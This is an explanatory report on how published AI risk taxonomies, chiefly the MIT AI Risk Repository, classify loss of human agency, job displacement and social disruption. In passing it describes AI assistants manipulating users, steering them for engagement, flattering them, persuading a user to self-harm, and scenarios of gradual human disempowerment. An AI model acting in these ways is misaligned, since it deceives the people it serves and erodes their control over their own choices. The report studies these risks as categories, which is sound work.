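# How taxonomies of AI risk classify harms to social order and human autonomy

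## What is a taxonomy of AI risk, and what makes two of them comparable?

A taxonomy of AI risk is a published scheme that sorts the ways artificial intelligence could do damage into named categories. University researchers, AI companies, audit firms, standards bodies and governments write them. A company might use one as a checklist before it releases a product, and a regulator might use one to decide what a law covers. Some taxonomies have dozens of headings, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of the science for governments, uses only three: malicious use, malfunctions, and "systemic risks", meaning risks from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society.

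Most taxonomies of AI risk are recent. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 74 documents that classify AI risks, all but five of them published after 2020, and extracted 1,725 entries. The resulting collection, the MIT AI Risk Repository, brings together lists that differ in how many categories they use, where the boundaries run, and where they place people's loss of control over their own lives, the loss of jobs, and damage to the institutions that hold a society together. Some of these differences are real and others are only a matter of wording, and a few defined terms are needed to tell them apart.

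### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers can argue that an AI system is safe enough to use, gives the standard definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and a risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm is the damage itself. If a chatbot gives confident but wrong medical advice, the advice is a hazard. A patient who stops taking a necessary drug because of it and falls ill has suffered a harm. The risk is the possibility of that illness, and it grows with the number of patients who consult the chatbot. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), make the same point with a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if many people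 live nearby.

Writers on AI often use "hazards", "risks" and "threats" interchangeably, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out, although each word has its own meaning in the field it came from. Even careful official usage varies. Perset and Aranda use "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm and "AI incident" for an event that did. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, makes much the same distinction but uses the terms "harm issue" and "harm event", according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026).

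"Risk" can also be defined without reference to probability or severity. Slattery and colleagues adopt a definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, on which an AI risk is the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with developing or deploying AI. Their database records neither probability nor severity. This definition suits taxonomies better than the engineers' definition does, because an entry on a list is evidence that somebody thought a kind of damage possible and worth naming, but not of how likely or how bad the damage is. The same is true of a category with many entries.

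The wording of definitions also changes between editions of the same document. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed "social disruption" among its examples of the harm a hazard might cause, along with loss of life, injury and environmental damage. The 2026 glossary keeps only loss of life and injury. Because these are only examples, the definition is as broad as before, but anyone searching the 2026 wording for harm to society would not find it.

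### Coding and crosswalks

Coding means assigning an item to a category by a written rule. Suppose a researcher finds the entry "AI-generated disinformation" in a paper, and her scheme has one category for misinformation and another for malicious actors. The entry fits both. Slattery and colleagues' rule for their list of harms is to choose the single most relevant category, so she has to pick one, and a colleague might pick the other. When Slattery's team coded risks by cause, they set aside "damage to political and economic institutions" as too broad to place. This is a problem for studying harms to social order, because people who worry about them tend to describe them in similarly broad phrases. One team member coded each risk, with discussion where it seemed useful, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would put the same risk in the same category, so any count based on their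 coding is uncertain too.

A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of another. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, built one for the audit firm Eticas that links its categories to 18 outside frameworks. They grade each link as exact, close, broad, narrow or related. A broad match means that the outside category is wider than the Eticas one; a narrow match means that it covers less. Take the Eticas category "PII leakage", where PII stands for personally identifiable information:

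| Outside category | Grade of match |
|---|---|
| IBM's "revealing personal information in output" | Exact |
| The MIT repository's category for privacy leaks | Exact |
| "Data Privacy" in the US standards agency's guidance on generative AI | Close |
| The EU AI Act's article on confidentiality attacks | Narrow |

The grades are judgements by the firm's own auditors, who treat them as open to revision. At least one looks generous, because the MIT category also covers an AI system correctly inferring private facts about someone, which is different from leaking them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues are stricter about their category of worse outcomes for protected groups. They record ten links and call none of them exact, partly because some frameworks list actions, such as carrying out an impact assessment, where Eticas lists a harm.

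The direction of a crosswalk also matters. One that starts from the Eticas categories can't show what Eticas lacks, because a missing category never gets a row. So Galdon Clavell and colleagues also started from the twelve risk areas in the US standards agency's guidance and looked for each of them in their own list. Seven had direct coverage, four had partial coverage, and intellectual property had no real counterpart.

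### Sorting by cause and sorting by kind of harm

Two taxonomies can resist comparison even when every term in them is clear, because they sort by different things. A causal taxonomy sorts risks by how they arise. Slattery and colleagues use three factors for this: whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether on purpose, and whether before or after the system goes into use. A domain taxonomy sorts by the kind of hazard or harm. Here are three invented risks with both kinds of label:

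| Risk | Who or what causes it | On purpose? | When | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A publisher replaces its translators with an AI system | People | Yes | In use | Loss of work |
| A political campaign forges recordings of election officials with AI | People | Yes | In use | Damage to elections |
| A chatbot gives voters the wrong polling date by mistake | AI system | No | In use | Damage to elections |

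Sorting by cause groups the publisher with the campaign, while sorting by harm groups the campaign with the chatbot. (Slattery and colleagues count any expected outcome of pursuing a goal as "on purpose", so the publisher's job cuts qualify even if the publisher regrets them.) Both groupings are correct, but nobody can expect their categories to match. Someone drafting a criminal law would want the grouping by cause, while an election commission would probably want the grouping by harm.

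Golpayegani and colleagues summarize the distinction as sources versus consequences. This is roughly right, but in practice domain taxonomies also sort some risks by cause. Slattery and colleagues' list of domains has a heading for malicious actors, which depends on who acts and why. A coder using it would again separate the forged recordings from the chatbot's mistake, although the damage to the election might be the same.

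Many lists mix the principles more freely than this. Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticize catalogues that put "dataset bias" beside "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity". Unbalanced data is the mechanism by which a hiring system comes to treat people unfairly, the unfair treatment is the harm, and a team that never thought to check may be the root cause. Because one problem can appear as three entries, counting entries across such lists is a poor way to measure how much attention a harm receives. Other schemes sort by stage of development or by ethical principle. China's official framework sorts risks by where they originate, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues attempt to map it only at the level of broad categories.

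### Overlaps and gaps

The categories in almost any classification should be mutually exclusive, meaning that no item fits in more than one, and exhaustive, meaning that every item fits somewhere. Library categories have to be mutually exclusive because a book can stand in only one place. Lists of AI risk rarely meet both standards, and a toy example shows why.

Closing a gap in a taxonomy of AI risk can create an overlap, and vice versa. A taxonomy might have two headings, "loss of jobs" and "loss of control over one's own decisions". If warehouse software sets the pace of work, allots shifts and chooses which workers to dismiss, a dismissed worker fits under both headings, while the electricity used by the software's data centre fits under neither. Adding a third heading, "harm to society", would cover the electricity, but it would also cover mass unemployment, which already belongs under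 "loss of jobs". Narrowing the first heading to jobs lost when an employer automates the work itself would leave the dismissed worker under only one heading. But it would exclude a translator who keeps the job at half the pay, who might have fit under a loose reading of "loss of jobs".

Slattery and colleagues found that many of the taxonomies they reviewed cover as much as possible and let risks fall under several headings, while others stay short and leave risks out. The usual way to combine full coverage with distinct categories is to add a catch-all, but it can absorb many of the risks. Slattery and colleagues' causal taxonomy is exclusive and exhaustive because each of its three factors has an "Other" option, and about a fifth of the coded risks ended up there on the question of who or what causes a risk. Their domain categories overlap, as they acknowledge, and each risk appears only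 once because they assign it to the single most relevant category. This rule makes the totals add up, but the categories still overlap, and readers who look only at the totals won't see that.

Two countries could correctly apply the same definition of an AI incident to the same event and still classify the harm differently. Perset and Aranda's definition covers four kinds of harm: to health, to critical infrastructure, to legal rights, and to property, communities or the environment. Intellectual property violations can fall under rights or property, depending on the right. Harm to democratic processes counts as disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections as critical infrastructure, and as harm to communities elsewhere.

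A few authors try to make their categories both complete and mutually exclusive. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) lists 66 types of harm, divided at the top level into harms to systems, such as infrastructure and the environment, and harms to individuals. The paper reports that the taxonomy can place the harms from more than 1,500 recorded AI incidents, which is a serious test of completeness. Its exclusivity is less convincing, because the failure of a water system, one of the 66 types, would soon harm individuals too by making people sick.

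### One word for two things, two words for one

In psychology, a jingle error is treating two different things as one because they share a name, and a jangle error is treating one thing as two because it has two names.

Slattery and colleagues use "privacy" to illustrate the problem. In one taxonomy the word refers to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data, and in another it means freedom from government surveillance. A developer can address the leak by removing personal details from the data before training, but that would not protect a citizen whose government uses AI to track people, where the system may be working as intended. A researcher who counts both taxonomies as "covering privacy" has made a jingle error. Reading Eticas's "PII leakage" and IBM's "revealing personal information in output" as two risks would be a jangle error. Eticas has since renamed its category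 "sensitive information leakage" and widened it to include business secrets, so whether the two names still refer to the same risk depends on the edition.

Several terms related to the harms in this report carry the same danger. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that "control" can mean the whole task of steering AI systems where people want, or only certain safeguards meant for artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical AI that would match people at nearly all mental work. Neither meaning refers to a person's control over their own life. "Systemic risk" also has two official meanings. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that come from changes in behaviour, organisations and society, but warn in their glossary that the EU AI Act uses it for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

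Searching for shared words is easy, but it misses categories that express the same idea in different words. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) presents a taxonomy of risks from AI agents at work and reports separate tests of whether its 15 categories and 44 sub-categories were distinct in vocabulary and in meaning. Passing such tests shows that the headings within one taxonomy differ from each other, but not whether they match the headings in another taxonomy.

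### Three groups of harm that run together

The harms at issue here fall into three groups: loss of agency, labour displacement and social disruption.

Loss of agency means that people lose the ability to make or influence decisions that matter to them. Its boundary is unclear because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, there is no consensus definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI. Labour displacement means that work passes from people to AI systems, with a loss of jobs or hours. It overlaps with loss of agency because earning a wage also gives people influence, through their ability to strike and their choices as consumers. Social disruption means damage to shared institutions, norms and trust. It is hard to isolate because it can arise by itself or follow from either of the other harms.

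In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) link lost work, lost influence and failing institutions in one account of a possible future. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because both need people's labour. If AI systems replace that labour, a state that relies on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. A coder who can choose only one category could reasonably file this scenario under any of the three.

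## How does the MIT AI Risk Repository classify these harms?

The MIT AI Risk Repository divides AI risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Loss of agency has its own subdomain, labour displacement shares one with inequality, and social disruption appears in several. Credo AI, an AI governance company, used the Repository as a starting point for its own taxonomy. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page, the research group that maintains the Repository reports more than 360 citations of its work.

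### From 17,288 records to 1,725 risks

In April 2024 Slattery and colleagues searched seven preprint servers and Scopus, a database of academic papers. They looked for work whose title, abstract or keywords combined AI with a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". The search, references they followed up and suggestions from experts yielded 17,288 separate records.

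Two members of the team read titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their decisions and showed them the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 7,945 records, when relevant ones no longer appeared, and left the other 9,343 unread. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Only 21 of the 43 came from the keyword search. The rest came from experts and from following citations, so a keyword search alone probably misses many taxonomies of AI risk.

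The collection has since grown through recommendations. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first edition, in August 2024, included 43 documents and about 770 risks. Three later editions added 13, 9 and 9 documents, bringing the total to 74.

The Repository excludes documents on only one kind of risk, one industry or one place. It would leave out a long paper on AI and unemployment but include a general list that gives unemployment a single line. Its count for job loss therefore reflects how general lists treat the subject, and a low count doesn't mean that researchers neglect it.

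Five people then copied out the categories and subcategories in each document, keeping the original wording. The team could classify 1,506 of the 1,725 resulting entries by kind of harm. The others lacked detail or did not describe a risk. One taxonomy, for example, listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining how regulation was a risk.

### Fitting the risks to an existing taxonomy

Slattery and colleagues did not draw up their categories from scratch. They used a method called "best fit" framework synthesis, which works like this:

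1. Pick a published taxonomy that comes close to covering the material.
2. Code a sample of risks against it.
3. Look for themes among the risks that do not fit, and add or change categories to hold them.
4. Repeat with more risks until all the relevant ones fit.

Starting from an existing taxonomy is quicker than grouping hundreds of entries from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it influences how coders see everything else. They tried to limit this effect by coding each risk as it was worded in the source, without guessing at the intended meaning.

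The repository's classification of kinds of harm started from a taxonomy of risks from language models (AI systems that produce text) that Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2022. That taxonomy was among the most cited in the collection and had already gone through several versions. It had 20 categories in six areas. One category covered inequality and job quality, but none covered loss of agency, although Weidinger and colleagues noted under misinformation that false beliefs could threaten a person's autonomy.

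The table shows how the subdomains closest to loss of agency, labour displacement and social disruption developed:

| Nearest category in the starting taxonomy | First revision | Final name |
|---|---|---|
| None | Delegating essential decisions to AI, causing loss of skills, autonomy, or meaning | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Anthropomorphizing systems can lead to overreliance and unsafe use | Overreliance on AI, unsafe use, and loss of social connection | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use |
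| Disparate access to benefits due to hardware, software, skill constraints | Unfair distribution of benefits | 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits |
| Increasing inequality and negative effects on job quality | Unchanged | 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality |
| Undermining creative economies | Undermining economic and cultural value of human effort | 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
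| None | Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | 3.2, unchanged |

### How loss of agency became a subdomain

Alexander Saeri, one of the team, coded a first sample of 100 risks against the starting taxonomy. Some risks fit one of its six areas but none of the categories in that area. He and Slattery discussed the results and turned the themes they found among these risks into new categories. One was "Delegating essential decisions to AI, causing loss of skills, autonomy, or meaning", which they put in the area for human-computer interaction.

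Saeri then coded another 100 risks, and the team reworded several labels to suit AI systems other than language models. The category became "Loss of human agency and autonomy" at this stage. Slattery and colleagues give no separate reason for this change, but it altered what the label covers by removing the draft's mechanism, delegation, and reducing the number of results from three to one.

The new name covers more cases. When an automated system refuses someone a loan, that person has not delegated anything, so the draft name would not obviously have applied. But the new name no longer mentions lost skills or lost meaning. Only the definition does, where it describes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" or unable to shape a fulfilling life. A reader scanning the list of subdomains for deskilling would therefore miss it.

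Saeri used the revised list to code the remaining 577 risks of the first edition. The team settled the short definitions that the Repository now uses only after he had finished, so he coded all 777 risks from earlier working descriptions. By then the list had 23 subdomains, and a later edition added the 24th, on risks from AI systems interacting with each other.

The starting taxonomy also influenced where the Repository places loss of agency. Its six areas, some of them renamed, became the Repository's first six domains, and the team added a seventh for failures of AI systems themselves. Loss of agency is in the fifth domain, human-computer interaction. The Repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes this domain as covering problematic relationships between humans and AI systems. The sixth domain covers effects on society,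 the economy and governance.

Classifying loss of agency under human-computer interaction suits the case of a person who lets a chatbot choose their career, but it suits a population that loses its influence over employers and governments much less well, because those people might never use an AI system. If the team had started from a taxonomy of effects on society, it might well have put loss of agency beside jobs and inequality.

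### What the subdomains cover

The definitions here are paraphrases. The percentages for each subdomain are the share of coded risks that fall in it and the share of documents that contain at least one of those risks.

| Subdomain | What it covers | Risks | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | People trust AI systems too much, depend on them or become attached to them | 4% | 33% |
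| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | People hand key decisions to AI systems, or AI systems make decisions that reduce people's control | 3% | 34% |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Power and resources collect in the hands of those who own or can use powerful AI systems | 4% | 41% |
| 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | AI widens inequality by automating jobs, making work worse or leaving workers open to exploitation | 4% | 44% |
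| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | AI reproduces creative and skilled work, which upsets industries that depend on it and makes culture more uniform | 2% | 32% |
| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | Personalized AI-generated misinformation leaves people without shared facts and weakens social cohesion and politics | 1% | 16% |

The share of documents is a better guide than the share of risks to how many authors recognize a harm, because a document that splits a topic into many subheadings adds many entries. Toxic content appears in 33% of the documents, almost the same share as loss of agency, but it makes up 8% of the risks, against 3% for loss of agency. The most likely reason is that lists of toxic content have separate entries for hate speech, pornography, profanity and so on. Loss of agency gets about two entries in each document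 that includes it.

The definition of subdomain 6.2 includes job loss, but its name mentions only the quality of employment. This focus on job quality comes from the name used in the starting taxonomy. A reader who knows only the subdomain's name could reasonably conclude that the Repository has no category for unemployment.

The definitions also overlap. Slattery and colleagues mention harm to people's autonomy in the definitions of loss of agency, overreliance, and false or misleading information. Rising inequality appears under both power centralization and employment. An illustrator's loss of commissions to an image generator could fall under employment, because AI has automated the job, or under the devaluation of human effort, because it has reproduced the illustrator's style.

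Slattery and colleagues include job loss in their long description of loss of agency. The description starts with individuals, who may get out of the habit of thinking for themselves or drift into lives they would not have chosen. It then turns to organisations that hand control to AI systems to save money or keep up with competitors. If enough organisations do this, Slattery and colleagues write, the result could be "widespread job displacement" and a public that feels more and more helpless. Their long description of subdomain 6.2 also covers mass unemployment, so under their descriptions large-scale job loss can belong in either subdomain. They cite only one document for the sentence about job displacement, a 2021 paper by Lambert Hogenhout on ethical AI at the United Nations, so the overlap doesn't show that authors often treat the two subdomains together.

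Social disruption is harder to find. Loss of consensus reality comes closest but covers only damage that spreads through information. Deliberate attempts to manipulate politics go under the category of disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, in the domain for malicious actors. Slattery and colleagues raise the possibility of a totalitarian regime under power centralization, and they include destabilized economic and social systems in their definition of the devaluation of human effort. A researcher who used loss of consensus reality to measure concern about social order would find it in 16% of the documents, while disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale appears in 51%.

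(The website and the 2026 paper use nearly the same definitions, but two subdomains have swapped numbers. Fraud is 4.3 in the paper and 4.2 on the website, and cyberattacks and weapons are the other way round. Anyone combining data from both should match by name.)

### One subdomain for each risk

The Repository puts each risk only in its most relevant category, even though the categories overlap. This is its most important rule for comparing loss of agency with labour displacement.

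Suppose a document contains this entry: "Councils replace benefits officers with AI systems, so that staff lose their jobs and claimants have nobody to appeal to." The first half is about employment and the second is about agency. If the coder chooses employment, the entry isn't counted under loss of agency, and the code doesn't show that agency was also a possible choice.

The effect could be large for a small subdomain such as loss of agency, which has 3% of the coded risks, or about 45 entries. If ten entries now under employment would fit equally well under loss of agency, moving them would increase its total by more than a fifth. The 3% is best read as the share of risks that are *mainly* about loss of agency. The share that involve it must be at least as large, but the published totals cannot show how much larger.

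The team handled the same difficulty differently when it coded causes, giving the code "Other" to any risk that fit more than one answer, such as one that arises both before and after an AI system goes into use. The totals therefore reflect doubts about the cause of a risk but not about the kind of harm.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of experts by many of the same researchers, acknowledges the overlap with a different example. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The paper's own discussion also mixes agency with economics. It raises the concern behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people will lose influence once economies and states no longer need them, while discussing a group of risks that includes unemployment and power centralization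 but not loss of agency.

### Who or what causes the harm?

The team also coded who or what each document presents as the cause of a risk. The results for the same six subdomains are:

| Subdomain | People | AI system | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 26% | 24% | 50% |
| Power centralization | 69% | 6% | 25% |
| Inequality and employment quality | 46% | 33% | 20% |
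| Devaluation of human effort | 48% | 35% | 16% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 23% | 36% | 41% |
| *All coded risks* | *38%* | *42%* | *20%* |

Of all 24 subdomains, loss of agency has the highest share of risks whose cause is classified as "Other". On intent, 13% of its risks are intentional, 39% are unintentional and 48% are "Other", compared with 35%, 22% and 43% for employment. When cause and intent are combined, the largest group of employment risks, a quarter of them, involves people acting on purpose, as when an employer decides to automate. The largest group for loss of agency, 35%, is "Other" on both.

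These figures depend on how each source worded a risk, because the team coded risks as the sources presented them. "AI could take over whole industries" presents the AI system as the cause, while "employers could replace their staff with AI" presents people as the cause, though both sentences might describe the same redundancies. Slattery and colleagues attribute 33% of employment risks to AI systems, but that share may reflect the sources' phrasing as much as any belief that AI systems decide whom to dismiss.

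Slattery and colleagues suggest two explanations for mixed results like those for loss of agency, overreliance and privacy. Either the literature on these risks is more contested and less consistent, or the risks are more complex.

There are good reasons to think that loss of agency has complex causes. When someone delegates a decision, a person hands it over and an AI system makes it, so a coder classifying "people come to rely on AI for everyday choices" would have good reason not to attribute the risk to either one alone. The definition of loss of agency also covers AI systems that make decisions nobody delegated to them.

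But "Other" also includes risks whose cause the source doesn't make clear. An entry consisting only of the words "loss of human autonomy" would go there because it is short, not because it is contested or complex. Such entries probably make up much of the 50%, since Slattery and colleagues observe that existing taxonomies rarely discuss interactions between people and AI systems explicitly.

An early draft of the causal taxonomy would have helped to settle the question, because it had separate codes for risks that came from both the AI system and something outside it, and for risks whose cause was unclear. The team later reduced each part of the taxonomy to two main options and "Other", because most clearly described risks fitted one of the two. This made coding simpler but grouped complex cases with vague ones.

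### How much weight the figures can bear

The percentages depend on the judgement of single coders, which outsiders have not yet tested. To check decisions about which documents to include, two members of Slattery's team separately screened 23 records and agreed on 21, but the team has no comparable figure for the coding.

This matters most in small subdomains. Loss of agency has about 45 entries, so each one accounts for roughly two percentage points. If a second coder moved five of them from "Other" to "people", the share for people would rise from 26% to about 37%, "Other" would fall from 50% to about 39%, and AI systems would stay at 24%. Loss of agency would then no longer have the highest share of "Other". A few different coding decisions could also shrink the gap between loss of agency (34% of documents) and employment (44%), which is about seven documents.

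The Repository covers only documents in English, because the team lacked the resources to find and translate others. Eleven of its 74 documents still have corresponding authors in China, compared with 22 in the United States and 14 in the United Kingdom, and the 74 include an English version of China's official framework. But a category that appears only in documents written in Chinese, French or Spanish could not have influenced the list. This matters especially for social order, which has a meaning in Chinese official texts that English-language lists may lack.

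The database also doesn't record how one risk leads to another. If people lose their jobs and then their political influence, it can list both harms but has no way to show that the first caused the second.

The Repository does not record how likely or how severe a risk is. Saeri and colleagues partly filled this gap in late 2025 with a Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that the risk in each of the Repository's subdomains would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy.

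With no new precautions, the experts put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. They put it above 10% for only five risks if governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective measures. Two of those five were inequality and unemployment (11%) and power centralization (11%). Loss of agency was not among the five, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%, so its chance must be between 5% and 10%.

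This does not show that the experts consider unemployment worse than loss of agency. Mass unemployment could easily cost more than $100 billion, but lost agency has no obvious price and would have to qualify as intangible damage. Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds for different kinds of damage may not be equivalent, and that some experts may have focused on the kind that was easiest to measure. They also note that the percentages summarize beliefs and are not calibrated forecasts.

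The survey shows that the number of entries for a risk is a poor measure of how much it concerns experts. Loss of consensus reality makes up 1% of the Repository's risks and appears in 16% of its documents, but 21.6% of the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed named it among the three risks that worried them most, the same proportion that named dangerous AI capabilities.

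## What do taxonomies mean by loss of human agency or autonomy?

The 45 or so entries that the MIT AI Risk Repository files under loss of agency do not all describe the same harm. Some concern a chatbot that talks one person into a bad decision, and others concern the future of humanity. Four meanings recur in the literature. Take Dana, an invented nurse who uses an AI assistant to manage her money:

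- Manipulation: the assistant steers Dana into a loan that she would have refused if she had understood how it was influencing her.
- Dependence: after years of leaving her finances to the assistant, Dana can no longer draw up a budget without it.
- Delegation: Dana's bank leaves its lending decisions to an AI system, which turns her down, and nobody at the bank can explain or reverse the decision.
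- Collective disempowerment: AI systems make most decisions about lending and investment, and people in general, bankers included, have little influence over what the economy produces.

Each of these can happen without the others. An AI assistant can manipulate someone who still budgets well, and a bank's AI system can reject an applicant who has never used a chatbot. The remedies also differ. Redesigning the assistant might stop the manipulation, and a right of appeal would help the rejected applicant, but neither would give people in general more influence over the economy.

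Searching for the word "autonomy" doesn't separate these meanings. It also returns passages about machines, because AI researchers use the same word for a system's ability to act without supervision. For example, when Kulveit and colleagues mention "testing for autonomy", they mean tests of AI systems.

### How autonomy became a category at Google DeepMind

Researchers at Google DeepMind have published three closely related taxonomies, and only the last uses autonomy as a heading. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas. One area, "human-computer interaction harms", covers what can go wrong when people trust a chatbot too much or treat it as human.

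Two risks in that area come close to loss of autonomy. One is overreliance. People who find a chatbot human-like may overestimate its abilities, ask it for psychotherapy and come to trust it blindly. The other is manipulation, although the paper mostly discusses privacy under this heading. In its example, a user asks what to cook for dinner and the chatbot asks how the user is feeling, which could be a way to collect information about the user's emotions. The paper has two names for this risk, one that mentions manipulation and one that mentions only obtaining private information.

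The taxonomy discusses individual autonomy under malicious uses. A political campaign could train a model on someone's past messages, use it to predict how that person would react to different appeals, and send the one most likely to work. Weidinger and colleagues leave out collective disempowerment because they exclude risks that depend on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away.

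The 2022 version, which Slattery and colleagues later used as their starting point, also had an area for human-computer interaction and no category for autonomy. The change came a year later, when Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, extended the taxonomy to systems that produce images, audio and video. One of its six areas is "Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms", which contains four risks:

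| Risk | Example in the paper | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of personal integrity | Someone makes a deepfake of a person without their consent | Control over one's likeness |
| Persuasion and manipulation | An AI assistant persuades a user to harm themselves | Manipulation |
| Overreliance | Heavy use weakens people's critical thinking | Dependence |
| Misappropriation and exploitation | A developer trains a model on an artist's work without consent | Control over one's work |

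Half of the paper's category concerns a fifth meaning of autonomy, control over one's own likeness and work. None of the four risks is about humanity as a whole. None is about a decision that people cannot contest either, although the paper's short definition of the area includes AI systems "circumventing meaningful human control", which sounds like delegation.

Human-computer interaction used to be a heading in the taxonomy and is now a level of testing. Weidinger and colleagues propose testing AI systems at three levels: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. A tester can look for any kind of harm at the second level, interaction, which may be why interaction is no longer listed as a kind of harm itself. The MIT repository still has the older arrangement, with loss of agency inside a domain for human-computer interaction. If Slattery and colleagues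 had based it on the 2023 taxonomy, autonomy might have had its own domain, with deepfakes and copyright in it.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) credits the autonomy category to the 2022 paper, whose taxonomy does not include it. The six areas the catalog lists are from the 2023 version.

How common the harm appears also depends on what the category includes. According to Rao and colleagues, an earlier study used DeepMind's taxonomy to classify news reports of AI failures in the AI Incident Database, and autonomy and integrity was one of the two most frequent kinds of harm. In their own comparison, which covers the same database, threats to human agency, governance problems and effects on society together account for fewer than 15% of incidents. The two studies used different methods and dates, but deepfakes may explain part of the gap, because a forged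 video of a celebrity fits DeepMind's category but has no obvious place in one that is only about agency.

### Losing control of one's own life

Iason Gabriel, a co-author of the 2021 and 2023 taxonomies, also led *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a long study of AI systems that act on a user's behalf. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the MIT repository's records, lists 42 entries under loss of agency, seven of them from this study.

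One of the seven is "self-actualisation harms", which hinder a person from pursuing a fulfilling life. PromptRiskDB's *Self-Actualisation Harms* reproduces the passage, which starts with manipulation. An assistant can try to increase engagement by learning what a user likes or by steering the user towards things that hold their attention, and it can be hard to tell which is happening. Small shifts in the user's behaviour may add up to a life they would not have chosen.

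The same passage also covers dependence on assistants and harm to whole communities. People might leave important choices to an assistant and lose trust in their own judgement, especially if the assistant flatters them or sounds authoritative when it is wrong. A community could lose some of its ability to decide its own future if assistants shape public opinion or mediate democratic processes.

This entry combines at least three kinds of loss, and the repository codes all of them as caused by an AI system, intentionally, after deployment. These codes fit an assistant that steers its user much better than they fit a user who drifts into dependence, because dependence can develop without anyone intending it, and the user contributes to it as much as the system does.

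### Faces, voices and copyright

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, wrote for the general public. More than 25 volunteers developed the taxonomy from a collection of over 1,500 incidents and issues, and "Autonomy" is one of its nine main types of harm. They define it as losing the ability or right to make decisions and to control one's identity or output. It has four subcategories:

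- loss of autonomy or agency, meaning the ability to make informed decisions or pursue goals
- impersonation and identity theft
- loss of intellectual property, including copyright
- loss of personality rights, such as control over the commercial use of one's name or image

Only the first matches what most readers would expect. Manipulation and over-reliance are under "Psychological" instead. Of the taxonomies covered so far, only this one and DeepMind's of 2023 have a main heading for autonomy. They classify likeness and copyright the same way, but manipulation and dependence differently. A researcher who assumed the two headings cover the same harms because their names match would make a jingle error.

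Likeness and copyright arguably belong under autonomy. A singer whose cloned voice advertises a product she dislikes has lost a say in how her own voice is used. She has probably lost income too, and Abercrombie and colleagues let coders record both harms, along with any others they find in the incident.

Putting manipulation under psychological harm is harder to defend. That category covers damage to mental health, and the definition of manipulation does mention addiction and anxiety as possible results. But a chatbot can covertly steer a voter without harming the voter's mental health. The voter has lost a free choice, which is closer to the taxonomy's own definition of autonomy.

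Harms from delegating decisions to AI mostly fall in yet another category. If a faulty system cuts off someone's benefits and the person has no fair way to challenge the decision, the closest subcategories are loss of benefits and loss of due process, both under human rights.

These decisions affect Abercrombie and colleagues' comparison of their taxonomy with eight others. They find autonomy in only three of the eight but psychological harm in seven. A taxonomy that covers the risks of manipulative chatbots at length could be counted under psychological harm and still appear to omit autonomy.

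### Enfeeblement

Dependence can also affect a whole civilisation. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, include "enfeeblement" among eight speculative hazards that could contribute to an existential catastrophe, one that permanently limits humanity's potential. They describe roughly this sequence:

1. AI systems do more and more work faster and more cheaply than people.
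2. Organisations hand control to AI systems in order to keep up.
3. People become economically irrelevant, and those who have lost their jobs find it hard to return.
4. With little reason to learn anything, people lose knowledge and skills.
5. Humanity depends completely on machines and can no longer govern itself.

The sequence starts with labour displacement, continues with delegation and dependence, and ends in collective disempowerment. The MIT repository puts the whole sequence in one category, loss of agency.

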